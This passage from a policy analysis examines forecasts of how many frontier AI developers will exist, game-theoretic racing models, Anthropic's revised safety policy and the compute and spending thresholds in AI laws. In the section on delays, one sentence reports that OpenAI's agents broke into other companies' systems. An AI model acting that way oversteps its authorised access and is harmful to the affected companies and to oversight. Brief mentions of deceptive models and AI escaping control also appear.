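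| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW | Superforecasters 86 GW, public 83 GW |
| Value of top AI companies per employee, end of 2030 | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million | – |
| Three companies worth $10 billion each with at most five employees | – | 50% chance by end of 2032 | Superforecasters 2033, public 2031 |
| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system on safety grounds | – | 50% chance by 2030 | 25% by 2028, 75% by 2034 |

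The investment series covers only some private deals and leaves out spending by listed companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as the series is forecast to show for 2030. The data-centre forecast is easier to compare with other projections. *Europe 2031* projects about 370 gigawatts for AI alone in 2031, four times what LEAP's median expert expects for all very large data centres in 2030.

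The last question in the table nearly resolved two days after the survey closed, when the US government issued its June 2026 order on Anthropic's two best models. The order didn't count because the question covered only restrictions on a first release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A legislator who wants to know whether governments will intervene would probably count it.

None of these questions covers how many frontier developers there will be, but other forecasters have addressed parts of that question. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Sentinel treats that score as the level of Anthropic's Fable 5. March 2027 is at least nine months after Fable 5 came out, so the forecast fits the lags of six to eight months that CAISI has measured.

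*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts. They gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

### Have experts been too cautious?

Experts have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so this single result is weak evidence.

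The error on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is harder to dismiss. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median expert expected the best score to be 75% by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had argued for fast progress, but his own forecast for the end of 2026 was only 32%. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends.

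An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. But they overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI progress may still judge market structure correctly. Suppose they expected a leading developer to reach some benchmark score in 2028 and a follower to match it in 2029, but the two got there in 2026 and 2027. Both forecasts would be two years too late, but the predicted one-year lag would be correct. Benchmark records show how accurate forecasts of the best model were, whereas the number of frontier developers depends on the gap between models.

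Forecasts of revenue and training costs are more relevant, and have also been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for frontier revenue now looks too high. In the earlier tournament, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4.

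In the entry model, these two errors push the number of developers in opposite directions, so someone who corrected both forecasts upwards still wouldn't know whether to expect more developers or fewer.

Nobody can score CFR's answers until 2035, and scoring them will first require deciding what counts as an actor. Panels could build a track record on this question sooner by forecasting every year how many organisations will have a model within six months of the best one. After three or four years, officials would know whether the forecasters tend to guess too high or too low.

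## Whether fewer developers make AI safer

If the CFR respondents who expect only a few frontier developers in 2035 are right, governments will still disagree about whether that is good for safety. One argument is that developers cut corners when rivals are close, so having fewer rivals should make them more careful. The opposing argument is that a world relying on two or three companies is very vulnerable to a mistake by any one of them, and that governments may depend on these companies too much to discipline them.

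### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the first argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

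A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams. If µ is 5, skill usually decides the race.

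Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and e is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win, it has a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the stronger team chose a higher safety level, the weaker team would do better by overtaking. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

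In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams. If the gap in this example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster doubles to 80%.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

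In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and it chooses s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1). The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

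The levels depend on the choice of µ, so only the comparisons are informative.

### What more teams, hostility and information do

More teams increase the risk in every column of the table. When nobody knows the capabilities, each team wins less often with five teams than with two. It therefore suffers less often from its own carelessness, but a cut in safety improves its chances of winning just as much. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the top two teams are closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), which is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

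Hostility can matter as much as the number of developers. In the first column, the risk depends on hostility (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so two teams at e = 1 are as dangerous as four at e = 0.5. If a dozen companies consolidate into one American and one Chinese project that distrust each other deeply, the extra hostility could cancel much of the benefit of having fewer developers. Developers could also reduce hostility without merging, for example by promising to share very large profits, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies with the same model.

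More surprisingly, the case with no information is the safest. Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on hostility and on µ. At e = 0.5 in the table, public information is safer.

The rule that more teams mean more risk has one exception. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1% if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

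Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But their model assumes that a merger changes nobody's capability. If a third team joined the one at 0.5 and together they reached 0.7, the gap to the leader would fall to 0.1 and the risk would double, even though there would be fewer teams. A merger that includes the leader would probably widen the gap and reduce the risk. Forecasting the gap between the first and second developers may therefore be more useful for safety policy than forecasting the number of developers.

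The model also assumes a single race in which only the winner's AI can do harm. In practice, developers who are behind also release their models, often with open weights, so each careless developer adds to the risk. On the other hand, developers lose less by coming second when there are customers for several products, so they have less incentive to cut corners.

### Later models that change the result

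In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the chance of winning rise more gradually with the size of the lead and apply the model to states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead produces a large advantage. States that learn more about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Whether a government should publish what it knows about foreign developers therefore depends on what it has found.

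A developer's willingness to take risks may depend on whether it is ahead or behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that has fallen behind holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, but this restraint can fail if the state is very capable and its rival is very hostile. People seem less patient than the states in that model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment risk far less than a company does, but the result is a reason to watch the companies that are behind, even in a market with one careful leader.

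*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing developers stop improving their technology. Going further exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits, while a firm that stops can still earn money from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level at which the extra profit from advancing isn't worth the risk, even if its rival stands still. Either firm can stop there knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. A monopolist also takes some risk, but stops at or before that level.

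If the firms learn late when a rival has stopped, they race too far, and with a long enough delay they may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster news does not always help, because a firm may prefer not to stop until it has proof that its rival has.

This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, because Armstrong and colleagues study whether developers know how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh study whether developers know that their rivals have stopped. A regulator could keep capability measurements confidential and publish confirmed pauses.

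Fudenberg and Koh say their limit on how far firms go also applies with more than two firms. Their main example divides a prize among the firms according to their technology. For n equally advanced firms, the incentive to go a little further is proportional to 1 − 1/n, the share of the prize a firm does not yet hold. This share is 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.95 with twenty, so going from two developers to five increases the incentive twice as much as going from five to twenty. If this example is a fair guide, whether a forecaster expects two developers or five matters more than whether they expect five or dozens.

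### The case for few developers

Supervisors can check each developer more often when there are few of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this shortens the delay before others learn that a developer has stopped. Agreements are also easier because fewer pairs of developers have to trust each other.

A concentrated market also leaves each developer more money for safety. In the entry model with V of $200 billion and a fixed cost of $5 billion, each developer has about $0.6 billion left after paying for its model if there are five, and about $17 billion if there are two. A safety programme costing each developer $2 billion would push all five into a loss, but would take only about 12% of what each of the two has left. However, profits that large attract new entrants unless something keeps them out, and a developer with one close rival may spend the money on a larger training run instead.

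Extra time could help safety more than extra money. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers can use each generation of AI for safety research for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. They would then probably make less safety progress by the time AI reaches any given capability. This supports having fewer developers only if those developers go more slowly. A single company using AI to automate its research might go faster than five companies without it.

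### The case for many

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written with help from experts nominated by some 30 countries, lists market concentration among the systemic risks of AI. If banks, hospitals and government offices all rely on the same few models, one defect can affect them all at once. The report also warns that concentration gives a few companies great power over how AI develops.

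Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike had plenty of competitors, but that didn't help an airline that had installed only CrowdStrike's product, so a market with many suppliers can still have single points of failure.

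Whether having more developers reduces the danger depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure, independently of the others. With one developer, there is a 1% chance each year that all customers lose service. With five equal developers, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all five do, and customers of a failed developer can switch to another. For hospital software, five developers are clearly better. But if a single failure can do irreversible harm, for example by letting an AI system escape human control, five developers are almost five times as dangerous as one.

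The failures may also not be independent, because developers share suppliers such as TSMC and the large cloud companies. The number of developers is a poor guide to how well the industry would survive the loss of one of these suppliers.

Competition both helps and hinders outside scrutiny. Customers and researchers can compare several developers' models and notice when one is unusually unsafe. But a developer with rivals has a reason to keep secrets. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 and thought the public version understated how much the company's progress had sped up. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster.

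The argument that a dominant developer would have too much political power is harder to test. A government can hardly shut down the only company that runs its hospitals' software, and officials who depend on one developer for technical advice can't easily tell when the advice is self-serving. But having several developers doesn't prevent lobbying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

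Several developers can also improve one another's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic recruits someone who admires one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023. A monopolist would have no other developer to copy and would not have to compete with one for staff.

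### Anthropic's revision of its safety policy

That first policy also provides the best-known evidence for the opposite effect. In September 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix makes three further commitments that depend on competitors:

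| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument themselves | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
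| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the leader's behavior in the racing model, where the leader delays for safety by as much as its lead allows and no more. None of the three commitments requires a delay when a competitor is both close and careless, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

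The second commitment also becomes less likely to apply as the number of developers grows, because every relevant competitor has to qualify. If each has an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the condition holds 80% of the time with one competitor and 33% of the time with five.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited tests that often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". An executive put more weight on rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports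 that the executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The revision shows that a developer known for caution was unwilling to promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI had taken a similar position in April 2025, when it revised its policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

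This doesn't prove that closer rivals caused the change. Version 3.0 says that the situation it guards against, a careful developer pausing while others go ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also made the original promise when it was behind OpenAI. The promise may have become harder to keep as Anthropic's models approached the thresholds. A company that wants to drop a burdensome commitment also has good reason to blame competition.

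We also can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have kept the promise with two rivals instead of five, because the number of rivals, the capability of the models and the politics all changed between 2023 and 2026, and nobody can separate their effects using one company. The revision could still make other developers less careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

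### Delays despite close rivals

Developers have also slowed down without an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents broke into other companies' systems. The accident evidently changed OpenAI's behaviour while it still had close rivals.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. On 30 November he proposed slowing the whole industry and announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

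These delays are evidence that close competition doesn't always override caution. They are still compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows, because both of Anthropic's delays were short enough that it could expect to stay near the front.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the second delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop because they can see each other stop, so rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a delay they can't verify.

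Anthropic's conditional commitments may soon be tested. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Version 3.0 was meant to use the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If the current version does too, the first commitment could require Anthropic to delay whenever it has a significant lead. The appendix to version 3.0 doesn't specify how many months count as significant, so Anthropic would decide.

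## Turning forecasts into the scope of laws

Anthropic could leave a "significant lead" undefined because it applies its own policy. Legislators have to specify in advance which developers a law covers, usually with a numerical threshold, and how well that threshold works depends on how the industry develops. The European Union set a threshold for training compute. California, New York and Illinois set a higher compute threshold and added one for the developer's revenue.

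### The European threshold

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this standard. Developers should know early that they will exceed this threshold because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, they have to allocate the computing power in advance.

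Under guidance from the European Commission, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider. The Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

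The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays fixed, so the presumption gets less accurate every year. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The Commission would have to raise the threshold to pick out the most advanced models, but lower it to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, and a threshold that low would cover hundreds of models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend using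 the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models and giving up on tracking fixed levels of capability.

The Commission has been slow to act. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

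The European Commission can now fine companies that it selects using a threshold from 2023, and there is no sign that the threshold has changed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began on 2 August.

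Below the systemic-risk tier, the Act has lighter duties for all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. In its first enforcement letters, sent on 29 August, the Commission's AI Office put formal questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The lower tier must include more companies than that, since those that had complied did not get this letter.

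The guidelines also limit when the law applies to companies that modify someone else's model, a possibility Kumar and Manning had raised. A modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This keeps the number of regulated companies down, but it can treat similar models differently. A company that trains a model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the Commission, while one that adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP normally has no provider's duties, even though the total compute is the same.

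### The American thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the American threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and required developers to report to the government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules issued in Biden's last days in office, placed requirements on "controlled models" above the same threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

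California, New York and Illinois kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and define a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more compute than that. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), every frontier developer in Illinois has to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit.

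| Rule | Models or developers in scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption; others by designation | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
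| New York RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York's law covers a model only if the computing cost more than $100 million, but Crowell & Moring do not mention this condition. Skadden may be describing an earlier version of the law, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York overhauled its act after passing it. At current prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a few hundred million dollars, so the condition would make little difference until prices fall.

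The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer. However, in December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would hold up in court without clearer authority from Congress.

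The federal government has moved away from fixed numbers. A recent order by President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and lets the director of the National Security Agency define the term. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants legislation, claims that the administration regularly stops releases on criteria it has not specified. An official with that much discretion can respond to a new kind of model within days. But developers can't tell in advance whether the scheme covers them, and nobody can check whether the official treats them alike.

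### How many companies lawmakers had in mind

No legislature appears to have published a forecast of how many companies its law would cover, and the public statements are vague. In its early 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission expected systemic-risk models to come from "a handful of companies". The phrase "a handful of actors" appears in Capitol News Illinois's report on the signing of SB 315.

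The laws regulate developers, so forecasts of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP don't show how many companies will be regulated. Crowell & Moring tell clients that the regulated population "will grow rapidly", because only a handful of models exceed that threshold today and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But if six companies train all 200 models, a state has 200 model reports to read and only six audits to follow up.

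According to Caputo (2025), the European threshold and the 2023 order were both based on the expectation that developers would keep improving their models by scaling up pre-training, which needs resources that regulators can track and only large companies can afford. A compute threshold would then cover the most capable models and exempt other developers. If progress comes from other methods, the same threshold may cover the wrong companies.

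### One start-up under three rules

Suppose a start-up has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has revenue of $50 million a year. The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | Where the line is | Is the start-up in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, with three times the compute |
| Compute and revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million | No, it is below both |
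| Frontier-connected threshold | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the largest run | No, it has three-fifths of the compute |

None of the rules measures how dangerous the model is, but the catch-up formula gives a rough idea of how capable it might be. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, the start-up is about 14 months behind the leader when algorithmic progress is slow (g = 3) and eight months behind when it is fast (g = 16). The start-up's model may therefore be able to break into company networks if last year's best models could, and two of the three rules would not cover it. If those earlier models were harmless, the fixed threshold would make a small company evaluate and report on risks that don't exist.

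The European rule makes this second error less serious, because the start-up can argue that a model with a seventeenth of the leader's compute is not among the most advanced. But the AI Office has to examine the argument, and if a hundred developers of mid-sized models make the same case, it spends its time on models that nobody is worried about.

### How each rule goes wrong

A fixed threshold suits an industry in which large training runs stay rare. If they become common, Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the threshold will cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Legislators could raise the threshold on a schedule, but if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, it would have to double every six months to keep up, which is faster than most governments can legislate. A law can instead let an agency update the threshold,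 as the AI Act does. This has been riskier in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses this obstacle. An American legislature that wants an agency to update a threshold should therefore say so explicitly.

A revenue test works well if the developers who can do the most damage also have the most customers. But it exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model before selling anything. It also takes effect late, so a company that starts selling in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December does not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The test fails only partly in the state laws, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still has the basic duties whatever it earns.

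The revenue test can also cover too many companies, because the laws count all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may cost less than $100 million by 2030. A bank or a car maker could then train a model of that scale for its own use and need the same yearly audit as OpenAI, even though its model would be far behind the frontier. Counting only AI revenue would fix this, but it would give companies such as Google, which sells AI inside other products, a reason to classify that revenue as non-AI.

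A frontier-connected threshold works only if the most serious dangers keep coming from models close to the leader. By the catch-up formula, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run's compute excludes models more than about seven to 11 months behind. That cutoff makes sense only if society has adapted to last year's capabilities by then. The measured lag of the best open-weight models is similar, so small errors in setting the threshold determine whether the law covers them.

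Regulators also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. If the true figure in the example were 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, not 5 × 10²⁵. Requiring developers to report all large runs would solve this problem. The law could also keep each model in scope for at least two years, or measure from the fifth-largest run, so that models don't drop out as soon as a rival trains a bigger one. Both changes would lengthen the list of covered models, which would reduce some of the stability that makes a moving threshold attractive.

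Another option is to measure how many people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another Joint Research Centre study, proposes a way to do this. Reach matters for harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a model that one criminal could use to attack a power grid.

### Regulating companies instead of models

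All three rules start from a model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law should start from the company. Their example would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and it doesn't represent government policy.

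Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together as one system without any of them crossing the threshold.

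Compute is also hard to define. Developers restart failed runs from an earlier checkpoint, and legislators have to decide whether the lost work counts. If developers use a covered model to find a better way to train its successor, the successor may need too little compute to be covered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated or discarded work would let developers hide much of what they do. Erben and colleagues would count everything that contributes to the final model unless a rule excludes it. States can write such rules, but they might write different ones, and the same model could then be covered in California but not in Illinois.

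A law could apply only when a model shows dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such behaviour, even though the public depends on them to find it. This seems right to me as an argument against using behaviour to decide whether a law applies, but a law that already covers a company can still require it to test for that behaviour.

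Other risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where one bad process can suddenly make a safe product dangerous and where American law often bases requirements on the size of the institution. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a maker's later actions rarely make a finished drug riskier.

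To compare their rule with the others, suppose that the start-up spends $400 million a year on research and that its circumstances then change:

| | Fixed 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ and $500m revenue | Tenth of the largest run | $1bn research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up as described | Yes | No | No | No |
| It raises capital, spends $2 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while revenue stays at $50 million | Yes | Basic duties only | Yes | Yes |
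| A rival then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Yes | Basic duties only | No | Yes |
| A follower copies the start-up's new model for $100 million and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No |

The spending rule covers the start-up once it becomes a serious developer and continues to cover it when a rival overtakes it. Like the other three rules, it does not cover the follower. A regulator could apply the fixed threshold to the follower by counting the compute of the model it copied. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting that compute, but the regulator would first have to prove the copying.

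Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. First, companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. Second, dangerous capabilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier. They concede that their rule might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer for those developers, but argue that the leading companies would still need special supervision.

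The second answer makes the proposal depend on a forecast. If five to ten companies remain the main source of danger, a spending rule covers them and few others. In a future like Open Frontier, it covers the companies that matter least. DeepSeek probably spent less than $50 million on the research computing behind V3, and $50 million is a twentieth of the proposed trigger.

Spending is also harder for outsiders to check than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company can help to verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets. But only the developer knows how much of its payroll went to advanced AI, and at a company like Google that share depends partly on accounting choices. The $1 billion threshold would need updating too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold, which is plausible,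 but OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow by about 80% in 2025. A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest spender, as a frontier-connected threshold is tied to the largest training run. A tenth of OpenAI's projected $9 billion for 2025 would have been $900 million, close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure.

The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches. A developer comes into scope because of its model, but many of the duties concern the company, such as protecting whistleblowers and publishing a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The US executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, which is closer to their idea. According to an article in Lawfare, critics fear that the industry would capture such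 a body or that its rules would be stifling. The risk of capture would depend partly on the number of members, since two or three companies could dominate a body of five more easily than one of thirty.

### Which forecasts influenced a rule

A rule can match a forecast without being based on it. Kumar and Manning published their model counts in April 2025, more than a year after European lawmakers had settled on 10²⁵ FLOP and three months after the Diffusion Framework, so the counts can't have influenced either threshold. The state laws came later, but no public record shows that legislators used the counts. A simpler explanation is that they copied their threshold from earlier rules. The 2023 order had already used 10²⁶, and Crowell & Moring describes California's law as the model for Illinois's.

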